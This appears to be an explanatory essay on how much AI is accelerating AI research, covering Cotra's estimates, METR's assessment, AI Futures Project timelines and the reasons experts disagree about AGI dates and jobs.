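Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated in three steps how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen its unredacted version.

She starts by separating algorithms from training compute. Capability depends on the two multiplied together, so on a logarithmic scale the pace is the sum of their growth rates, *a* for algorithms and *c* for compute. METR says that compute growth did not speed up. Algorithms must then have improved *m* times as fast as before, where

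*ma* + *c* = 2(*a* + *c*), so *m* = 2 + *c*/*a*.

*m* is 3 if algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next step separates researchers' labour from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, with the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. To make discoveries *m* times as fast with no extra growth in experiment compute, labour must speed up by a factor of *m*², which is 4 to 9.

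Finally, researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Companies used to compensate by hiring more people and buying more chips. After some months of faster progress, researchers have reached harder ideas than they otherwise would have, but their number has grown only at its old rate. AI has to make up the difference, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold.

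She prefers to picture a researcher who gets ten days of work done in each calendar day. She warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, since ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

The result depends heavily on METR's figure. This table shows the results of the first two steps for other values, assuming that algorithms and compute previously contributed equally.

| Overall pace due to AI | Algorithms must improve | Labour speed-up needed |
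| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The estimate is just as sensitive to the weight given to labour. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, the required labour speed-up is about 6 if labour and experiment compute have equal weights, 3.7 if labour has a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, and 21 if those weights are reversed. Nobody has measured these weights well, so "tenfold" is best read as somewhere between three and a few dozen.

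### What researchers report about themselves

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra thinks 12 is surprisingly close to her estimate of 10.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain on a task doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that a staff survey Anthropic used in its February risk report provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

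Part of the difficulty is that people confuse speed with value. In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Some of the tasks people do much faster with AI may be ones they wouldn't have bothered with otherwise.

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps at all. METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The tools slowed them down by 20%, although the developers believed they were working faster. METR started a larger trial with newer tools that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable and says these refusals probably make the measured benefit too low, since the people who gain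 most from AI are likely to stay away.

The 2025 trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it shows how inaccurate self-reports can be. Data on output are a partial check on them. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues is a reason for caution, because the developers in it wrote 17 times as much code but released only 1.3 times as much software.

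Run backwards, Cotra's simple model gives an overall pace about 2.2 times the old one if researchers really work 12 times as fast, and about 1.4 times if they work three times as fast. Both figures are within METR's range, so even someone who divides the self-reports by four should expect a noticeable acceleration. The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's team had seen the surveys before it settled on a doubling.

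### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

Lifland and colleagues first remove the part of the acceleration that METR doesn't credit to AI, which leaves a pace 1.7 times the historical one (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). They then use several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
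| Extend staff's self-reported labour speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is the ability to choose experiments that are worth running. The first method places AI's taste on a scale of human researchers and estimates when it will surpass the best of them. It doesn't account for further acceleration from AI, so if the method is otherwise right, its dates are too late. Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, and much of the disagreement is about whether it can.

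The third method uses a measure that Anthropic published in September. According to the company, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. The date depends on the assumed curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 90% at the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points, which often describes how a technology spreads, reaches 90% around February 2027. The last few per cent may also be the hardest, and the 26% figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

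The full model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions, such as how much AI helps and how quickly ideas run out. In November the forecasters kept the assumptions and discarded every simulated future without a 1.7-fold speed-up by that month. Half of the remaining futures had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later.

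This filter removed most of the model's futures. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance. The forecasters acknowledge this and have looked for the flaw in the model, but they haven't reached a firm conclusion. The flaw may still affect the futures that passed the filter.

The filter also treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose someone had trusted the old model and given the 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 20% of the time if the true figure were lower. After reading METR's report, that person should believe in the speed-up with a probability of

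(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

If METR would make that mistake only 5% of the time, the answer is 40%. The forecasters had good reasons to trust METR more than their own model, and the simpler methods don't depend on the filter. But nearly all the methods use figures from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A one-off doubling in the speed of AI research would bring automation dates forward modestly. The forecasts for 2027 depend on a stronger effect, often called recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this loop reaches superintelligence within a year.

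The loop speeds up only if AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the next doubling of the algorithms' efficiency takes four months, and each doubling after that needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each doubling also doubles the pace of research, the second takes three months and the third two and a quarter. However many doublings there are, they take less than 16 months in total. Real progress would hit some limit first, but it would be extremely fast until then.

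If, as in Cotra's second step, experiment compute matters as much as labour and doesn't grow, doubling the labour multiplies research output by only √2, or about 1.41. That is less than the 1.5 needed, so each doubling takes about 6% longer than the one before, and the loop gradually slows. This case is too pessimistic, because developers' compute is still growing. But two people who agree about how capable AI is and how hard the problems are can still disagree about whether an explosion follows, because they disagree about how much research depends on experiment compute.

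Labour may be an even poorer substitute for experiments than Cotra assumes. Suppose that unlimited labour could at most double the rate at which algorithms improve, because researchers would always be waiting for results. With the same kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues used for software, a tenfold labour speed-up would make algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast and raise the overall pace to 1.4 times its old level. Even unlimited labour could not raise it above 1.5 times.

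If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of research, experiments can't be holding research back that much. If AI has sped it up by a factor of only 1.4, as in the comparison with all developers, they could be, and most of the possible acceleration would already have happened. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the details. METR says its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current one.

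### Evidence from research tasks

The best evidence against a fast loop comes from agents that attempt real research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Models have also designed AI evaluations for METR, and Kinniment and colleagues found none of them useful. However, the Kirgis study covers only two cases, and Anthropic's internal models are newer than Opus 4.8.

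Naam makes a broader case from OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies. By November he was arguing that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks was falling further behind the AI 2027 scenario. In September he had interpreted OpenAI's results on those tasks as flat. That interpretation is now out of date, because OpenAI's success rates at least doubled between March and October. He used hardly any Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed.

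These findings are consistent with METR's, because METR attributed the acceleration mainly to AI that assists researchers. An agent that fails half of its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time, as the analyst's reports showed. But the findings are a problem for the next step in the argument, in which a company would rather have AI alone than the best human researchers. That would require AI that can choose the questions and recognise a bad result, and the public evidence on those skills is still poor.

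Other developers also say that AI is speeding up their research, but they offer less evidence. *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI's system card of 17 November rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a "High" rating meant roughly that the model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. The post also reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", and that chief executive Sundar Pichai expects further acceleration over the next year. None of these statements includes a measured pace.

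McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis within weeks, including how the company measures up to its safety policy. The analysis would be most useful if it broke down the 80%, showing how much each stage of training has sped up and how much of that is due to AI. Without that breakdown, outsiders will have to judge Anthropic's pace by the models it releases. If that pace has doubled and is still rising, its public models should gain clearly more than 15 points on Epoch's index during 2027.

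### Why office work would not follow at once

AI research is unusually well suited to AI. Most of it happens in code, its experiments produce numerical results, and the people who build the agents know what the work requires. They can give an agent access to their own systems without a customer's permission. An AI that does this work better than any person might still have no information about how a particular insurer settles claims.

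Lifland and colleagues are more confident that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027 than that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by then. They expect that automation to follow quickly because such a researcher would speed up the research needed for it. That speedup is plausible for problems that researchers can solve in a laboratory, such as getting models to learn from fewer corrections.

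Faster AI research helps less where the delay is outside the laboratory. If automated researchers made progress five times as fast as today, they would finish two years of research in about five months. But a firm that tests a sales plan on its customers would still have to wait three months for the result. Someone would still have to collect the unwritten rules of each workplace and approve the agent's access to its accounts, and factories would still have to make the chips to run millions of agents.

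## Why experts disagree about the next few years

Lifland and colleagues see roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects a less demanding milestone around 2050. Both groups know the field well, and much of the evidence is public. Part of the gap could come from wording, so it helps to restate both forecasts in the same terms before looking for deeper reasons.

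### Two forecasts on one definition

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks added 69 years to the answer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even two framings of the same definition can give dates 10 to 15 years apart. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and RAND's researchers checked it.) But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

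The AI Futures Project used a stricter definition than the institute, since AI that beats the top experts would almost certainly also beat the institute's 90th-percentile professional. It published a 35–65% chance, or about 50%, that AI would meet its definition by the end of 2027, so its estimate under the institute's definition should be at least that high.

Both forecasts also come with conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is feasible. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to matter would cut the 50% to 35%. The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly

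0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Under the same definition and with no conditions, one group gives AGI about a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the panel gives it about a 40% chance by 2050. Dropping the condition makes the panel's median later. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2050 to 2100, the median falls in the early 2060s.

The panel predicted when most of its members will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be a few years after it is developed. That difference in wording might explain three of the twenty-odd years between the two forecasts, but the rest is a disagreement about facts.

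Two other opposing groups agreed on a definition of "strong AGI" before they compared dates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025 they and three contributors to AI 2027 published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and so can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

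Forecasters who agreed on a definition of strong AGI still disagreed by decades about when it would arrive. At the time, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon. They thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Differences in values explain some disputes about AI, though they have little effect on forecast dates. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces arguments between pairs of commentators to their causes. One pair disagreed partly about what society owes the people whom automation harms. Another pair, arguing about jobs, disagreed only about whether AI is already displacing workers on a large scale or will in the foreseeable future.

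### Whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over

The joint essay says AI could beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on nearly all the benchmarks in use when it was written. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would mean much, because they believe the benchmarks fail to measure what makes a job hard to automate. A model could fix every bug in SWE-bench and still be unable to replace a software engineer. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but considers it small enough that benchmarks of AI research tasks are good evidence of how close that research is to automation.

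The results from 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor on how capable models are, since models still do far worse on whole freelance projects than on neatly packaged tasks. But scores on messy work have risen quickly, on the Remote Labor Index (partly because of better harnesses) and on OpenAI's own research tasks. This suggests that benchmark gains have at least some connection to real work.

Neither side has much evidence about tasks that take a lot of time or money to grade. A forecast for all office work depends on assumptions about these tasks that are, for now, mostly guesses.

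### Whether language models lack something essential

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that language models can't reach human-level intelligence however large they get. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his argument, a system that only predicts the next piece of text has no senses, no internal model of how the world works and no real ability to plan. He proposes a system that would observe the world and learn to represent it in abstract terms instead of predicting words. He still held this view in September 2026, when Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path".

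The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long wanted to combine deep learning with programs that follow explicit rules, is sceptical of deep learning more generally. In 2022 he wrote that it was "hitting a wall". Ilya Sutskever, who helped create ChatGPT and used to expect fast progress, now says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His change of mind makes the objection harder to dismiss as coming only from people who never believed in the technology.

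People who expect scaling to keep working argue that performance has improved predictably as compute and data have grown by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given a principled reason why this should stop at any particular size. But a shortage of data could limit scaling in practice. One estimate is that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers will use up the good public text written by people. Researchers don't yet know whether text generated by models can replace it.

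Some of the sceptics' best evidence was out of date within months. In April, *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, presented two results as signs that models lack general planning and reasoning. They came from the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent then passed 4.17% of projects, and ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games. By September the best scores were 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and the systems were still language models with tools. A defender of Marcus could say that these agents rely heavily on programs they write and run, which is close to the combination he wanted. Perhaps he deserves some credit for that, but employers will care only whether the system does the work.

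Learning on the job is the best remaining candidate for a missing ability, since agents still improve only a little with experience. Sceptics would also have a stronger case if language models couldn't invent the design that replaces them, a possibility Sarma and colleagues discuss. Automated research would then improve language models at an accelerating rate but never overcome their limits. To find out, they suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models do well on truly new kinds of task, and not only on familiar benchmarks, scaling is probably enough.

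Someone could accept all of LeCun's criticism and still expect human-level AI well before 2050. In October 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", though he added it could take much longer. A decade from then is 2034, which is closer to the dates AI 2027 gave in 2025 than to the expert panel's.

### Whether friction limits capability or only its use

Most people who expect slow change think firms will be slow to adopt capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that the obstacles that slow adoption also slow the development of capable AI. In their view, strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as its design, so no company can build it in a laboratory just by scaling up language models. It would have to come from a long back-and-forth between research and real-world use, and the real-world use would limit how fast that process could move.

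Self-driving cars are the best example for people who expect slower progress. Developers needed more than two decades to make them reliable, because a car has to cope with rare situations that engineers discover only by driving. *Lab vs. Life*, by Second Thoughts, points out that in AI 2027, by contrast, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a research lab. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to solve the remaining problems, including most of those that now make AI hard to use.

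Which experts are right probably depends on the kind of work. Developers can train a coding agent in-house, but only customers can show whether a sales plan works, so obstacles to using AI in sales also limit what it can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds up well for some office jobs but is weak for software.

METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis where it is weakest. Even there it isn't a clean test, because Anthropic sells coding tools to many programmers and learns from how they use them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

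### Trends or the history of earlier technologies

METR and the AI Futures Project extend measured trends. Ord also trusts trends but expects growth to slow from 2027. Economists more often reason from earlier technologies. Factories took more than forty years to make good use of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. Computers spread through offices for decades before their effects appeared in productivity statistics.

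Past technologies are useful for estimating how long firms take to reorganise, but much less useful for predicting when a capability will arrive. The electric motor worked well long before most factories were laid out to benefit from it. People who expect fast adoption of AI cite how quickly ChatGPT spread, which is weak evidence because signing up for a website is far easier than reorganising a firm. They also argue that a capable enough AI could help to install itself, which no motor could do. This is plausible for the technical work but not for getting approvals.

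Past forecasts also give some reason to doubt the later dates. An analysis of old predictions, based on limited data, found that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they made the forecast. The panel's date of 2050 was 24 years away and the superforecasters' date of 2047 was 21 years away, both within that range. Either date could still be right, but people may say "about two decades" when they have no better method.

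### Three camps in the argument about jobs

Tawil sorts the best-known views on AI and work into three camps.

| Camp | Who is in it | When AI will do many work tasks reliably | How strongly new jobs will appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmed | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Mustafa Suleyman, the economist Anton Korinek | Within 5–10 years | Weakly |
| Patient | Narayanan and Kapoor, the economist Daron Acemoglu | In more than 10 years | Moderately |
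| Excited | The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the economist David Autor | Views vary | Strongly |

The excited and alarmed camps disagree mainly about economics. The excited camp expects workers to move to tasks that AI can't do, customers to spend their savings on other services, and cheap AI to make new kinds of business possible. According to a study Tawil cites, Finnish firms that adopted automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 raised employment by 23% because they used the machinery to make new products. The alarmed camp replies that some savings create no new work. If one employee looks after four checkout machines that replaced four cashiers, the shop is more productive but has three fewer jobs.

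Andreessen could therefore accept all of Amodei's predictions about AI's abilities and still predict record job growth. Autor more cautiously describes his hopeful account as an argument about what is possible, not a forecast. Their optimism about jobs is no reason to doubt that AI will progress quickly.

One weakness of the map is that its timing question combines what AI can do with how fast firms adopt it. The map therefore places someone who expects excellent AI in 2029 but slow adoption until 2045 among the patient, along with someone who thinks language models are a dead end.

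### What divides the forecasters

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked separately how fast AI will progress and how that progress will affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then predicted economic outcomes both overall and within each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

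The researchers then broke down the variance in the economists' forecasts of US economic growth in 2030. About 84% of it was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth made up 16.1%, and disagreement about how far AI would progress made up only 0.3%. For forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects made up 39.7% and disagreement about its progress 0.2%. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

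A rough calculation shows why the 0.3% is so small. The typical economist expected growth of 3.3% a year after rapid progress and, averaging over the other two scenarios, about 2.3% otherwise. With a probability *p* of rapid progress, the overall forecast is

2.3% + *p* × (3.3% − 2.3%).

The middle half of the economists gave values of *p* between 6.7% and 20%. Moving from one end of that range to the other adds only 0.13 percentage points of growth, while the middle half of their growth forecasts spanned one percentage point.

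The same difference in *p* matters far more to someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, a figure that some economists have discussed. It changes their growth forecast by 3.7 points. Cunningham and Karger can therefore both be right, about different groups of people. Optimism about AI hardly matters to the disagreement among economists who expect even superb AI to change the economy gradually, but it matters a great deal to the disagreement between those economists and the AI Futures Project.

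Each scenario in the study combined office work with robotics, so two people could picture different machines under the same label. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the answers towards those rates. The economists disagreed about how fast AI itself will progress. A quarter gave slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

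### When opponents looked for a test

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagreed to see whether discussion would change their minds. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts spent months exchanging arguments and still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI.

In the second study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 22 people looked together for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. Both groups expected the answer to one of the best questions to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The study was about catastrophe, not automation,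 but the participants' views on how fast AI will progress affect their forecasts of both.

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. In the joint Asterisk essay that grew out of the workshop, they agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably still look much as it did in 2025. None of them would be very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

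The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor at first predicted nearly the same next few years, so their argument seemed unlikely to be settled soon. But the AI 2027 team had agreed "only barely", because Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030. A year later, Lifland and colleagues had moved much of their forecast into 2027. If Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their 2025 view, the two sides now disagree strongly about the next fourteen months.

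### Money, selection and inside knowledge

Forecasters may also disagree because their incentives differ. Heads of AI companies gain when investors expect fast progress. Heavy spending on data centres is weak evidence for their forecasts, because the firms that spend the most also make many of the boldest predictions and may be spending mainly out of fear of falling behind.

Commercial interest doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement, because AI experts' forecasts are close to everyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the economic survey gives the average chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 as 62% among AI experts, 61% among economists, 59% among the public and 55% among superforecasters. However, the AI experts included think-tank staff as well as company employees, and a chief executive has more at stake than either. The AI Futures Project has no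 AI model to sell, and its forecasts are among the most aggressive.

Sceptics have financial interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their thesis into a book for publication in 2027, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. LeCun has founded a company to build the kind of system he recommends. Both sides have a financial reason to maintain their positions in public, but money poorly explains why they adopted them.

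Selection effects probably distort the debate more. People who expect little from AI are less likely to spend their careers on it, so surveys of AI researchers may lean towards optimism. Superforecasters earned their title largely on short-term questions about world politics, where forecasts of little change are often right. Their forecast of when AI would succeed at the Mathematical Olympiad was ten years too late, which fits that explanation. Journalists add to the distortion because their headlines report Amodei's views more often than the median economist's estimate of a 10% chance of rapid progress.

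Access to unpublished models gives insiders a real but short-lived advantage. After seeing internal data that nobody outside could check, METR's researchers came to believe that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Yet companies tend to release their models within months, so access can explain why someone moves a date by half a year, but not by twenty years. Access doesn't prevent mistakes either. Amodei had full access when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Insiders also see little of the insurance offices and accounts departments where much of the automation would have to happen.

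### What would settle each dispute

The thresholds in the table are judgement calls, like those in the sample forecast, and people on both sides should argue about them before the results come in. The figures for work hours are the median forecasts for 2030 from the economists who gave estimates to Karger and colleagues. In 2024, AI assisted about 3% of US work hours.

| Dispute | Observation that would settle it | When |
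| --- | --- | --- |
| Do gains on well-specified tasks carry over to messy work? | The best agent passes more than half of the Remote Labor Index, or stays below a quarter while coding scores keep rising | End of 2027 |
| Do language models lack something that scaling won't supply? | In a six-month office trial, an agent built on a language model learns the job as well as a new employee, or stops improving early | Late 2027, if a trial starts by spring |
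| Does friction limit capability itself? | A new model does, or fails to do, 95% of the tasks in an occupation for which its developer had no customers and no special training tasks | Within a year of the first superhuman AI researcher, so 2028 on the AI Futures Project's dates |
| Will AI research feed on itself, or will progress slow? | The best public model gains clearly more than 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index during 2027, or fewer than 10 | January 2028 |
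| Are trends or earlier technologies the better guide to use? | AI assists about 24% of US work hours, as economists expect after rapid progress, or about 10%, as they expect overall | 2030, with yearly readings before then |
| Will new jobs replace the ones that AI takes over? | Most people who leave the first fully automatable occupation find work at similar pay, or most don't | About two years after agents can do that occupation |
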